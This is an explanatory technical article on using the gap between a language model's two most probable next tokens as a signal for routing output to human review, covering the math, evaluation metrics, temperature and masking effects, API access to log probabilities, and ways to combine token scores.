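# Token probability gaps as a signal for human review of language model output

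## Next-token probabilities and what a monitor does with them

A language model continues a passage by assigning a probability to every piece of text that could come next, picking one, appending it and repeating the process. Readers rarely see these probabilities, but they show how close each choice was. If the best candidate has a probability of 0.95, no other candidate can have more than 0.05. If the two best candidates have 0.47 and 0.43, the text could easily have continued differently. A monitor can detect such near-ties and send the output to a person to check. This takes little extra computation, since the model computes the probabilities anyway. How often a near-tie marks an error, rather than a place where either word would be good, depends a great deal on the kind of text.

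### How a model picks a token

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks, digits. A model has a fixed list of them, its vocabulary. At each step it computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the logit, which *Cautious Next Token Prediction* (2025) defines as the token's unnormalized score. Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

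$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how sharp the distribution is (*ARES*, 2025). A lower temperature shifts more of the probability to the leading candidates.

Take the sentence "The library opened in March." Suppose the model has written the first four words and, to keep the arithmetic short, has a vocabulary of only four tokens. (The numbers are invented.)

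| Next token | Logit | Probability at $T = 1$ | Probability at $T = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 3.0 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| May | 2.9 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| June | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| the | 0.5 | 0.04 | <0.01 |

The top-two gap is the probability of the most likely next token minus that of the second most likely. At a temperature of 1, the gap is very narrow, at 0.47 − 0.43 = 0.04. The model gives March and May nearly equal probabilities and June very little. At a temperature of 0.5, the same logits give a gap of 0.10. The model's information about the library is the same in both columns, so a gap means little unless the temperature is known.

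The quantity has no settled name, though plain "margin" is the most common term. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) calls it the vocabulary gap, and *Functional Entropy* (2026), which deals with computer code, calls it the probability margin. *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026) uses "margin of confidence" for one minus the gap, so larger values mean more uncertainty.

Under greedy choice, the model always takes the most likely token, so it writes March every time. Under sampling, it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so at a temperature of 1 it would write March in about 47 runs out of 100, May in 43 and June in 6. The token it writes may therefore not be the most likely one, as stated explicitly in the documentation of LangChain, a software library for building on language models.

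*ARES* points out that entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread over all possible next tokens, is a property of the distribution and not of the token drawn from it. The same is true of the top-two gap. A gap of 0.04 is the same whether the model draws March, May or June. If the leading token has a probability of 0.90 and the runner-up 0.05, the gap is 0.85 even in the one run out of twenty in which the model writes the runner-up. A monitor on sampled text that looks only at the gap will miss that unlikely word.

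### From probabilities to an alert

The monitor does its work in four steps:

1. It reads the probabilities of the leading candidates at each token.
2. It combines the gaps from many tokens into one score for a passage or an answer.
3. It compares the score with a threshold.
4. If the score falls on the wrong side, it raises a flag, and a person looks at the output.

OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a since-archived guide to the company's programming interface, includes an example of how to read token probabilities. The interface returns log probabilities, which are the natural logarithms of the probabilities. A value of 0 means certainty, and less likely tokens have more negative values. On request, the interface also returns up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. (LangChain's documentation gives a limit of 20, but a gap needs only two.) In the example, OpenAI asked its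 model GPT-4o mini to sort news headlines into technology, politics, sports or art. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, the two most likely tokens were "Art", with a log probability of about −0.028, and "Sports", with about −4.278. Exponentiating these values gives probabilities of 97.23% and 1.39%, so the top-two gap is roughly 0.96.

A one-word answer has only one gap that matters, but a paragraph has a hundred or more, and the monitor has to reduce them to something it can act on, such as their mean or the narrowest gap. The choice matters because a narrow gap at one word, such as the month in a date, barely changes the mean for a long, otherwise fluent paragraph.

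OpenAI's guide also gives a small example of the comparing and alerting steps. A program that tags articles could file every headline whose confidence exceeds a threshold and send the rest for manual review. Confidence here means the probability of the chosen category, not the gap between the top two, though the two scores are nearly equal for the orchestra headline. The choice of threshold depends as much on how many outputs people have time to read and how much harm an unread error does as on the model.

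The monitor uses only the model's output, the distribution over next tokens. Other detectors use the internal activations, the numbers that the model's layers compute on the way to the logits. A common design is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict from the activations whether an answer is wrong. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* compares a probe with six scores from the output distribution, including the mean top-two gap. Probes require access to the model's internals, which companies that run commercial models seldom give to outsiders.

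A gap monitor needs only the log probabilities from a single run of the model. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) could therefore include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose interfaces exposed the top 20 candidates per token. It had to leave out Anthropic's Claude models, which exposed no log probabilities at the time. But a score built from next-token probabilities can't pick up internal computation that is relevant to whether an answer is right if that computation doesn't change the probabilities.

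### Margin sampling, and what survives the move to generated text

The gap between a model's two best guesses was used before today's language models existed, originally for active learning. In active learning, a program has many unlabelled examples and a small budget for human labelling, so it chooses which examples people should label. Scheffer and colleagues (2001) applied this to information extraction, where a program marks the words in a document that name, for example, a company or a place. They selected the examples with the smallest gap between the two most likely labels. This method is called margin sampling.

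*Minimum-Margin Active Learning* (Jiang and Gupta, 2019) defines the margin for any classifier as the score of the best class minus the score of the second best, and credits the definition to Scheffer and colleagues. One of the paper's examples of a score is a neural network's softmax probability. When the classes are tokens, this margin is the top-two gap. The paper adds that margin sampling has no settings to tune and has proved hard to beat in experiments, which helps explain why people still use it.

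*An Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (Settles and Craven, 2008) applies the margin rule to whole sentences. Its model labels every word in a sentence. A search algorithm finds the two most probable complete labelings, and the margin is the difference between their probabilities. The counterpart for a language model would be the gap between its two most probable complete answers, which a list of candidates at each token does not contain. The monitor has a separate gap at each token instead, so it needs a step that combines them.

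Part of the old reasoning still applies. People's time is scarce, a model's near-ties are easy to find, and it seems sensible to spend the time there. A known weakness also carries over. In a simulation, Jiang and Gupta trained a classifier on 40 points and let margin sampling choose from 8,000 candidates. It chose points in a narrow band along the classifier's boundary between the classes. But a boundary learned from 40 points can be badly off, and then the band misses large regions where a label would have corrected it. Similarly, a narrow top-two gap marks where the model is undecided, which is not necessarily where it is wrong, since a model that gives 0.98 to the wrong month has a wide gap.

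(Another complaint of theirs, that large batches chosen by margin contain too many similar examples, matters less for a monitor. Ten near-identical examples teach a classifier little more than one does, but ten near-identical wrong answers to ten customers are still ten errors.)

The assumption that only one candidate can be right does not carry over from labelling to generated text. In the labelling task, "ACME" is the name of either an organization or a place, and a near-tie between the labels is doubt about which is true. Even there the assumption is slightly too simple, because human annotators often choose different and equally plausible labels, as Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023) note in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*. In generated text, several next tokens are very often correct. If the library opened in the spring, in March 1931, then "The library opened in" can correctly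 continue with "March", "the" (as in "the spring") or "1931".

In an example from OpenAI's guide, GPT-4o mini had to complete the fragment "My least favorite TV show", and the two leading candidates were "is" and "My", at 49.25% each. The top-two gap is zero, but neither token is a mistake, since "is" continues the sentence and "My" presumably starts it again. In the headline test, the runner-up to "Politics" for a headline about a mayor's transport plan was "Polit", a fragment of the same word. Its probability was negligible in that instance, but a closer split between a word and its own fragment would produce a narrow gap even though the answer was not in doubt.

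Baan and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that comes from the richness of language from uncertainty that comes from the model's shortcomings. Language itself creates uncertainty because a speaker can respond to the same context in many acceptable ways, and the set of possible responses is unbounded. Most text generators do not represent these sources separately, and the top-two gap cannot distinguish them because it is narrow both when the model lacks a fact and when the language offers a choice.

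The form of the output therefore matters in practice. OpenAI's headline prompt allowed four categories and required only the category name as output, which is close to the conditions in which margin sampling was developed. Writing a free-form summary is very different from those conditions.

### Judging the flags

A false alarm is a flag on correct output. For example, the model correctly writes that the library opened in "March", but the monitor flags the word because "May" was almost as probable. A miss is an error that the monitor doesn't flag, as when the model writes "March" with a probability of 0.98 but the library opened in October. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other, so counting either kind at a single threshold only partly measures how good the score is.

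The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) evaluates a score without setting a threshold. It is the probability that the score ranks a random correct output as more confident than a random wrong one. If the correct output has the wider gap in 80% of such pairs, the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC's drawback is that it doesn't account for how common errors are, which affects a reviewer's workload. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it raises 450 flags, of which 400 (89%) mark real errors. If only 50 are wrong, it raises 135 flags, of which 40 (30%) mark real errors. The monitor separates right from wrong answers equally well in both cases, so the AUROC is the same, but in the second case most of the flags the reviewer checks are false alarms.

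The precision-recall curve shows this. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong outputs that are flagged. In the example with 50 errors, precision is 0.30 and recall is 0.80, which gives one point on the curve; other thresholds give the other points. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number. Thoria and colleagues chose this area over AUROC as their main measure because the share of failures in their experiments ranged from 5% to 84%. The area expected from guessing changes with that share, so an area of 0.30 is far better than guessing when 5% of answers fail and far worse when half do. A precision-recall area can therefore be interpreted only alongside the failure rate.

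Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its outputs that are correct. A model that assigns 90% confidence to 200 answers is well calibrated at that level if 180 of them are right.

Ranking and calibration are separate properties, and a score can have one without the other. A score that gives 0.62 to every right answer and 0.60 to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC, but its values are meaningless as probabilities. A score that gives 0.70 to every answer, on a test where 70% of answers are right, is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which ones to check. A monitor needs good calibration if it shows reviewers a probability, such as "90% likely to be correct", but not if it only sorts a queue with the most doubtful output on top.

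The top-two gap measures how much more probability the model assigns to its first choice than to its second, not how likely the first choice is to be right. If the model assigns 47% to March and 43% to May, the gap of 0.04 does not mean that March has a 4% chance of being right. Converting gaps into calibrated probabilities requires a set of answers that people have already marked right or wrong.

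A model can also give a wrong answer a high probability. In another of OpenAI's examples, the model was given an article on the mathematician Ada Lovelace and had to state, true or false, whether it contained enough information to answer a question in full. For a question about the concepts she developed with Charles Babbage, which the article covers only in part, the model answered "True" with a probability of 99.59%. The top-two gap is at least 0.99, so a monitor would not have flagged the answer at any sensible threshold. OpenAI advises testing such thresholds on the task at hand before relying on them.

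## Computing the gap and comparing it with other confidence scores

The top-two gap is one of several ways to reduce a list of next-token probabilities to a single number. Many studies of error detection measure a different score, such as entropy, and their results don't automatically hold for the gap. The scores agree when the model is nearly certain but differ when it is less certain, which is when a monitor is needed.

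### The formulas

Let $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ be the token probabilities at one position, sorted from highest to lowest, and let $p(x)$ be the probability of the token $x$ that the model actually writes. Logarithms are natural unless another base is given.

| Score | Formula | Value at full certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Top-two gap | $m = p_1 - p_2$ | 1 |
| Log gap | $g = \ln p_1 - \ln p_2$ | no upper limit |
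| Top probability | $p_1$ | 1 |
| Entropy | $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ | 0 |
| Chosen-token log probability | $\ln p(x)$ | 0 |

Entropy is the only one of the five that rises with uncertainty.

In an example from OpenAI's guide to log probabilities, GPT-4o mini had to continue the fragment "My least favorite TV". Its two leading candidates were "show", with a log probability of −0.577, and "My", with −0.827. The log gap between them is 0.25. Exponentiating the log probabilities gives probabilities of 0.5618 and 0.4375, so the top-two gap is about 0.124.

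At a temperature of 1, the log gap equals the difference between the two logits, $z_1 - z_2$, because the softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same total, which cancels in the subtraction. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of this score, called the logit gap: the logit of the most likely token minus the logit of a token at any lower rank. In the paper's main comparison, the lower token is the one ranked twentieth, so the score can be large even when the top two candidates are exactly tied.

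The top-two gap and the log gap are linked by

$$m = (p_1 + p_2)\,\frac{e^{g}-1}{e^{g}+1}$$

The fraction depends only on how evenly the top two tokens split their combined probability, and the factor in front is that combined probability. Tokens at 0.667 and 0.333 have the same log gap as tokens at 0.02 and 0.01, 0.69, because the first token is twice as likely as the second in both pairs. The top-two gap is 0.33 for the first pair and 0.01 for the second. The log gap does not reflect the 97% of the probability that lies on other tokens in the second case.

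In their experiments, Thoria and colleagues compute five scores at each token: the top-two gap, the entropy, the negative logarithm of the top probability, the number of leading tokens needed to reach a combined probability of 0.9, and the share of listed tokens whose probability is at least 90% of the top token's. In the library example, that share is two out of four, because only March (0.47) and May (0.43) meet the threshold.

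Zhou and colleagues also use self-certainty, in a version that averages the negative log probabilities of the $K$ most likely tokens:

$$SC_K = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ln p_i$$

Self-certainty is high when the lower-ranked tokens are very improbable, and those tokens strongly influence it. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, dividing the third probability by 100 raises self-certainty by about 1.5 but changes the top-two gap by less than 0.01.

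### What a gap reveals about the top probability

Suppose a monitor knows only that the gap is $m$. The runner-up's probability is then $p_1 - m$. It can't be negative, so $p_1$ is at least $m$. The two leaders together can't exceed 1, so $2p_1 - m$ is at most 1. Therefore

$$m \le p_1 \le \frac{1+m}{2}$$

(The lower end is a limit. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary the exact minimum is $m + (1-m)/V$, and for a vocabulary of 100,000 the difference is too small to matter.)

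A gap of 0.90 means the top probability is between 0.90 and 0.95, so the two scores carry almost the same information when the gap is large. With a gap of 0.04, the top probability could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.52. The model might be splitting its probability almost evenly between two months or spreading it over dozens of candidates.

The reverse calculation helps when an interface returns only the top token's probability, $p_1$. The gap then lies between $2p_1 - 1$ (or zero, if that is negative) and $p_1$. This range is again narrow when the top probability is 0.95 (0.90 to 0.95), but much wider when it is 0.60 (0.20 to 0.60).

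When only two tokens have any real probability, as with an answer that must be "True" or "False", the gap equals $2p_1 - 1$. The log gap and the entropy also depend only on $p_1$ in this case, so all of these scores rank the answers in the same order. An experiment on yes-or-no questions therefore can't show whether the gap ranks answers better or worse than the top probability does, because the rankings can differ only when a third token has a meaningful share of the probability.

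### Two distributions with the same top probability

In two hypothetical cases, the model's most likely token has a probability of 0.60. In the first, four other tokens have 0.10 each. In the second, the next most likely token has 0.38 and a third has 0.02.

| Score | 0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.38, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Top-two gap | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Log gap | 1.79 | 0.46 |
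| Entropy (nats) | 1.23 | 0.75 |
| Tokens needed to reach 0.9 | 4 | 2 |

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. The second distribution is less certain by the top-two gap, but the first is less certain by entropy. The top probability doesn't distinguish them, and neither does the chosen-token log probability if the model picks the most probable token, since it is −0.51 in both.

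A narrow gap means that the second most likely token was almost as probable as the first, as when the model gives two months similar probabilities. High entropy means that the probability is spread over many tokens, whether or not any of them comes close to the most likely one. The top probability is the most likely token's share of the total, and the chosen-token log probability measures how improbable the written token was.

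Storaï and Hwang (2024), in *HARP*, object to scores of the first kind, which use only the two highest probabilities. They wanted to detect when a model hesitates so that it could process the input a second time, in a slightly altered form, before choosing a token. They considered an existing score based on the ratio of those two probabilities, but chose entropy because the ratio might miss subtler hesitation. In the first distribution, for example, the gap of 0.50 suggests fairly high confidence, even though 40% of the probability is scattered over four tokens.

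If the model's probabilities were accurate and only one token could be right, the top token would be wrong 40% of the time in both cases, so neither would have priority for review. Under those conditions, the top probability is the best possible score for ranking errors, and using the gap or the entropy instead cannot improve the ranking and may worsen it. These other scores can help when the model's probabilities are off in a way that depends on the shape of the distribution, or when several of the scattered tokens are acceptable continuations. Both happen in practice, but which score benefits has to be tested and can differ between tasks.

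An entropy threshold also depends on the units. Storaï and Hwang define entropy with base-2 logarithms, which give bits, and set their threshold at 1.0. The two distributions have entropies of about 1.77 and 1.09 bits, so both would trigger the second pass. If someone used the same threshold but computed entropy in nats, only the first would trigger it.

All of these scores also depend on the form of the text. Zhou and colleagues measured self-certainty, negative entropy, the log of the top probability and the logit gap to the twentieth token in five open-weight models, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. On every score and in every model, digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation averaged higher certainty than tokens made of ordinary letters. Later pieces of a split word also scored higher than its first piece, presumably because the opening letters leave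 few ways to finish the word. The study did not measure the top-two gap, but it probably behaves the same way, so a gap as small as 0.3 is probably rarer in the middle of a word than at its start.

### Temperature and masking

Temperature divides every logit by $T$ before the softmax, so the log gap becomes

$$g_T = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{T}$$

Changing the temperature multiplies every log gap in a text by the same factor. A monitor that ranks tokens by log gap will therefore produce the same list at a temperature of 0.5 as at 1, though any threshold it uses has to be scaled by that factor.

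The top-two gap has no such protection, because the softmax total includes the other candidates and their share changes too. Compare a position where the favourite has 0.40 and six others have 0.10 each with a position where two tokens have 0.67 and 0.33:

| Distribution at $T=1$ | Log gap, $T=1$ | Log gap, $T=0.5$ | Top-two gap, $T=1$ | Top-two gap, $T=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, then six at 0.10 | 1.39 | 2.77 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
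| 0.67, 0.33 | 0.71 | 1.42 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

At a temperature of 1, the first position has the narrower top-two gap, so a reviewer with time for one check would look there. At 0.5, the second position has the narrower gap. Lowering the temperature shifts probability from the six weak candidates at the first position to the top token there, while the strong runner-up at the second position keeps more of its share.

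The log gap is also easier to correct for temperature. If an interface computes its values at a temperature of 0.6, multiplying the log gap by 0.6 gives its value at a temperature of 1. Correcting the top-two gap also requires the probabilities of the other tokens, unless they are negligible.

Masking has a cruder effect. Many systems remove unlikely tokens before sampling, then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, while top-p keeps the most likely tokens that together make up a chosen share of the probability. With top-p at 0.5, only the top token remains in each of the earlier distributions, so its probability and the gap both rise to 1. If the monitor reads the values after this step, a token looks completely certain even when the runner-up had a probability of 0.38 before masking. With top-p at 0.9, that runner-up also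 remains, and the gap stays at 0.22.

Anyone building a monitor therefore has to know at which stage the interface takes the values. In vLLM, the software Thoria and colleagues used to run their open-weight models, this is a setting. According to an answer in *How to get probs directly*, a thread on the vLLM user forum, version 1 of the engine takes log probabilities from the model's raw output, before any of these adjustments. A code change submitted to vLLM makes an alternative mode, `processed_logprobs`, return the final values after temperature, top-k and top-p. The change was meant for people who train models by reinforcement learning and need the probabilities the system actually sampled from, but the raw values are safer for a review monitor.

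OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* doesn't state whether the values are calculated before or after temperature is applied. The code in OpenAI's older guide sets the temperature to 0, and as the temperature approaches 0, the top token's probability should approach 1. Yet for the headline about the tennis champion, "Sports" still had some probability behind "Art", so those values can't include the effect of temperature. But a server may treat 0 as a special instruction to pick the top token and never divide by it, so the example doesn't show whether the values would include that effect at a temperature of, say, 0.7.

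A developer can test whether the reported log probabilities are computed before or after temperature scaling by sending the same prompt at two temperatures and comparing the log gap at the first token, before the outputs can diverge. If doubling the temperature halves the log gap, the values are computed after scaling.

### When the model writes neither of the top two

Under sampling, the model can write any token that survives masking. In the distribution with four tokens at 0.10, it writes a token outside the top two in 30 runs out of 100, and in those runs the gap of 0.50 compares two tokens that it did not write. This happens in only 2 runs out of 100 in the distribution with one strong rival. The gap therefore most often compares the wrong tokens in scattered distributions, where it is also large enough to make the output look fairly safe.

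The written token may not be among the top candidates, so interfaces report it separately. Google Cloud's Vertex AI reference describes one list of chosen tokens and another of top candidates, with a warning that the chosen tokens may not appear among the candidates. In vLLM, each returned entry includes the token's rank as well as its log probability, so a monitor can see whether the written token was the most probable one or ranked lower.

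One simple fix is to subtract the probability of the most probable other token from the probability of the token the model wrote. If the model wrote its most probable token, the result is the ordinary top-two gap. If it wrote a token with probability 0.10 when the most probable token had 0.60, the result is −0.50, and a monitor that flags low values will catch it. Flagging low log probabilities of the written token would also catch this case, but the log probability doesn't show whether another token was more probable.

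If the written token is outside the 20 most likely, OpenAI returns −9999.0 instead of its log probability, as a code for "very unlikely". One such value in a 100-token answer lowers the average log probability to about −100 or below, while ordinary answers have averages close to zero. The answer may well deserve review, but the average no longer measures anything, so the program should handle the code separately.

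### Which interfaces return the probabilities

The gap needs only two log probabilities per token, so it can be computed from a very short list. Entropy, strictly, needs the whole vocabulary. Thoria and colleagues retrieved the top 200 values at each token from the open-weight models, which covered around 99% of the probability, and the top 20 from the commercial ones. Twenty will often be enough to estimate entropy, but a list of two can reverse the ranking. If the entropy sum stops after the second token, the scattered distribution from before gets 0.54 and the one with a strong rival gets 0.67, even though the scattered one has the higher entropy over the full vocabulary.

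Two candidates can still be too few if they are the same word. In OpenAI's autocomplete test, "show" appears twice among the three leading candidates after "My least favorite TV", and "because" appears twice in another list. The duplicates are different tokens that look identical, most likely because one begins with a space. In these examples the duplicate has less than 1% of the probability, so it barely affects the gap. But if a model split its probability evenly between two such tokens, the gap would be close to zero even though the word was not in doubt. A monitor can avoid this by requesting about five candidates and adding up the probabilities of equivalent ones before computing the gap.

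OpenAI lets users request up to 20 candidates per token and warns that it may return fewer, so a monitor should treat a missing runner-up's probability as unknown, not zero. Log probabilities are provided for tokens in the visible message but not for reasoning tokens, which the model generates while working towards its answer and which appear in the usage count.

The restriction goes further for OpenAI's newest models. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's developer guide, instructs developers to remove the log-probability parameters from a request unless they set the reasoning effort to `none`. GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, so a gap monitor cannot work with either. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but developers have to choose between letting the model reason and seeing its token probabilities. Asking the model to write out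 its steps in the visible answer partly avoids this tradeoff, since those tokens count as part of the message. The same condition applied to GPT-5.2, according to company guidance quoted by a participant in *GPT 5.2 not working with reusable prompts in responses api*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

Log probabilities may also fail to work on models documented as supporting them. Users in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. They got results when they asked for one candidate per token, but a server error when they asked for two. The top probability was therefore still available, but not the second one, which is needed to compute the gap. One user later got 20 candidates from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

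Much of the published evidence also comes from models that are being retired. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027. Anyone who tuned a threshold on GPT-4o's gaps will need new data to set one for its replacement.

Google has provided log probabilities less consistently. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini models on Vertex AI and presented them as a way to build more reliable applications. Users in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* later found that the values for the 2.5 series had disappeared overnight, and they could find no announcement. A user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro returned log probabilities for a time and then began to reject requests for them.

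In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked Google whether this was a bug. The reply on the company's forum was that it was intended and that the 3.x models no longer return log probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them at the time, so support had come back for at least part of the 2.5 series. Google's newer Interactions interface also lacks the relevant fields, as a developer noted in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*. Most of this comes from users' posts rather than formal documentation, though the posts are consistent. Anyone planning a monitor on Gemini should test the exact model first.

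Anthropic's Claude models, as already mentioned, returned no log probabilities when Thoria and colleagues ran their experiments.

Operators of open-weight models can choose how many log probabilities the server returns per token. In vLLM they set this limit with `max_logprobs`, according to an answer in *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, and tokens outside the returned list get no value. Reasoning tokens are available too, so Zhou and colleagues could average the logit gap separately over the reasoning, the closing summary and the final answer, which no one can currently do through OpenAI's interface. Gap monitoring is therefore easiest on open-weight models and on commercial models with reasoning switched off, and impossible on several of the systems that companies most want to deploy.

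A monitor should also have a rule for missing values, since access to token probabilities can end suddenly. Without one, the danger is that a program receiving no probabilities will find no narrow gaps and pass every output as confident.

### Rounding and near-ties

Computers store logits with limited precision, so when two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can decide which comes first. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the log probabilities of "is" and "My" after "My least favorite TV show" match to eight decimal places. Two unrelated words would be very unlikely to match this closely if the logits were precise, which suggests that the rounding can be coarse.

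In the guide's other examples, the difference between "Art" and "Sports" is 4.25, between "show" and "My" 0.25, and between "is" and "was" 4.125. All the differences within the guide's printed candidate lists are multiples of 0.125, apart from tiny discrepancies in the last digits. OpenAI doesn't comment on this, but it would be expected if the system had rounded the logits to steps of one eighth. bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, has exactly this spacing for numbers between 16 and 32.

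If that explanation is right, the smallest log gap above zero is 0.125. By the formula linking the two gaps, this corresponds to a top-two gap of about 0.06 when the leading pair has nearly all the probability. In such cases, thresholds of 0.01 and 0.05 would flag the same tokens, namely the exact ties, so adjusting the threshold between those values would have no effect.

Rounding also explains how the ranking can change from one run to the next. On a computer, the result of a sum can depend slightly on the order of its terms. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 plus 0.008 rounds to 1.01. A model's logits come from an enormous number of such sums, and a server may add the terms in a different order depending on its hardware and how many requests it processes at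 once.

Suppose two tokens have logits of 20.06 and 20.07 before the final rounding to steps of 0.125. The halfway point between the nearest steps is 20.0625, so the first rounds down to 20.0 and the second rounds up to 20.125, which puts the second token ahead by 0.125. If another run produces logits of 20.07 and 20.06 instead, the first token leads by 0.125. Greedy decoding then picks a different token, and all the text after it may change.

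OpenAI's API has a seed parameter, now deprecated, for repeating a sampled output. OpenAI describes it as a best effort and does not guarantee that the same request will give the same result.

The gap is less affected by this than the text is. In the example, the written word changes between runs, but the top-two gap at that position is about 0.06 in both, so the monitor would flag that position either way. After that word, the two runs continue with different sentences, which have different gaps, so one answer may fall below the threshold while the other passes. If someone regenerates an answer later to find out why the monitor flagged it, the gaps may differ from those that raised the flag, so it is safer to store the log probabilities with the original output.

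## Turning token gaps into one alarm

Flagging every paragraph that contains a narrow gap would send far too much to the reviewer, because many near-ties are harmless.

### Narrow gaps without an error

Synonyms are the simplest case. After "The library", a model may give "quickly" a probability of 0.40 and "soon" 0.35. The top-two gap is only 0.05, but the sentence is equally true with either word. A choice of format ("ten" or "10") can also produce a small gap, and so can the order of a text. After a person's birth, a biography can turn to her parents or her schooling, so the first token of the next sentence may be a near-tie even if the model would get both facts right.

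Code also has choices that don't affect correctness. A program that adds up a list needs a variable for the result, and `total` and `result` both work. The near-tie occurs where the name first appears. After that, only the chosen name is correct, and it should get nearly all the probability. A near-tie between `<` and `<=` a few lines later produces the same number in the monitor's log, but one of the two is usually a bug.

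When the tokenizer splits words into pieces, the choice between two synonyms tends to produce a narrow gap at the first piece. But if "Marburg" and "Marseille" both begin with the piece "Mar", a model that gives the two cities equal probability can have a wide gap at "Mar" and a near-tie at the next piece.

### Why one cutoff for all tokens misfires

Zhou and colleagues measured how much the kind of token matters, using 660,480 responses from their five models. The table shows two of their scores, averaged over models and datasets. The middle column shows the mean log probability converted back into a probability.

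| Kind of token | Mean log of top probability | As a probability | Mean logit gap to the 20th token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words and word pieces | −0.264 | 0.77 | 14.6 |
| Punctuation and formatting | −0.112 | 0.89 | 18.5 |
| Mathematical symbols | −0.078 | 0.93 | 19.6 |
| Digits | −0.022 | 0.98 | 23.1 |

Position within a word has a similar effect. In words of two pieces, the same conversion gives 0.80 for the first piece and 0.98 for the second. In words of three pieces the values are 0.77, 0.96 and 0.985. (Certainty doesn't always keep rising after the second piece. In four-piece words the last piece scored slightly lower than the third.)

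By the limits given earlier, a token with a top probability of 0.98 has a top-two gap of at least 0.96, while at 0.77 the gap can be as low as 0.54. A gap of 0.40 is therefore very unusual for a digit but much less so for an ordinary word. A single cutoff of 0.30 passes that digit but flags any ordinary word with a close synonym, so the monitor raises false alarms about wording and misses doubtful numbers, which are often what a reviewer should check.

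The mix of digits and words in a text also distorts its average gap. Based on the figures in the table, a text that is half digits and half words would have a mean logit gap of about 18.8, and one that is a tenth digits about 15.5, even if the model is as certain as usual about each kind of token. A worked calculation can therefore have a higher mean gap than a verbal explanation just because it contains more digits.

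Dropping the uninformative tokens has helped less than one might expect. Zhou and colleagues removed the later pieces of split words and numbers before averaging, which improved the ranking of right over wrong answers to the same question in only 6 to 8 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, depending on the score. Giving each of the four kinds of token a quarter of the weight helped in four of the five models, but raised the AUROC by only about 0.01 to 0.02. Both tests used means over whole responses, where one odd token has little effect. A rule based on the single lowest value depends much more on which tokens it includes.

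### Discounting differences of wording

A more ambitious remedy is to ask what the competing tokens mean. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) separates three kinds of uncertainty in a next-token distribution:

- which claim to make next, such as the opening date or the architect;
- which words to use for it, such as "quickly" or "soon";
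- which piece of information to give, such as March or May.

Only uncertainty about the information bears on whether the statement is true. The paper's score, claim-conditioned probability, is meant to measure that part and leave out the rest. At each token it compares the written word with its alternatives. It drops alternatives that would begin a different kind of claim and pools those that mean the same as the written word:

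$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{probability of options with the same meaning}}{\text{probability of options with the same or a conflicting meaning}}$$

Suppose a model gives "quickly" a probability of 0.40, "soon" 0.35 and "slowly" 0.05, and the remaining 0.20 goes to tokens that would make the sentence about something else. The top-two gap is only 0.05, but "quickly" and "soon" mean nearly the same thing here, so the score counts them together and comes to 0.75 / 0.80 = 0.94. If the model writes "March" at 0.47 and the only serious alternative is "May" at 0.43, the score is 0.47 / 0.90 = 0.52, which still indicates doubt.

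This method requires a second model, trained for natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The second model has to run on many candidate words, and its errors carry over to the monitor. For example, if it treats "May" as a paraphrase of "March", the monitor won't count real uncertainty about the month.

### Ways of combining the scores

The monitor still has to reduce the token scores to one number. For gaps $m_1, \ldots, m_n$, the usual rules are:

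| Rule | Score for the passage |
|---|---|
| Mean | the sum of all gaps divided by $n$ |
| Minimum | the narrowest gap |
| Quantile | the value that a chosen share of the gaps, such as 10%, does not exceed |
| Sliding window | the lowest mean over any $w$ consecutive tokens |
| Factual span | the mean or minimum over only the tokens that state a checkable fact |

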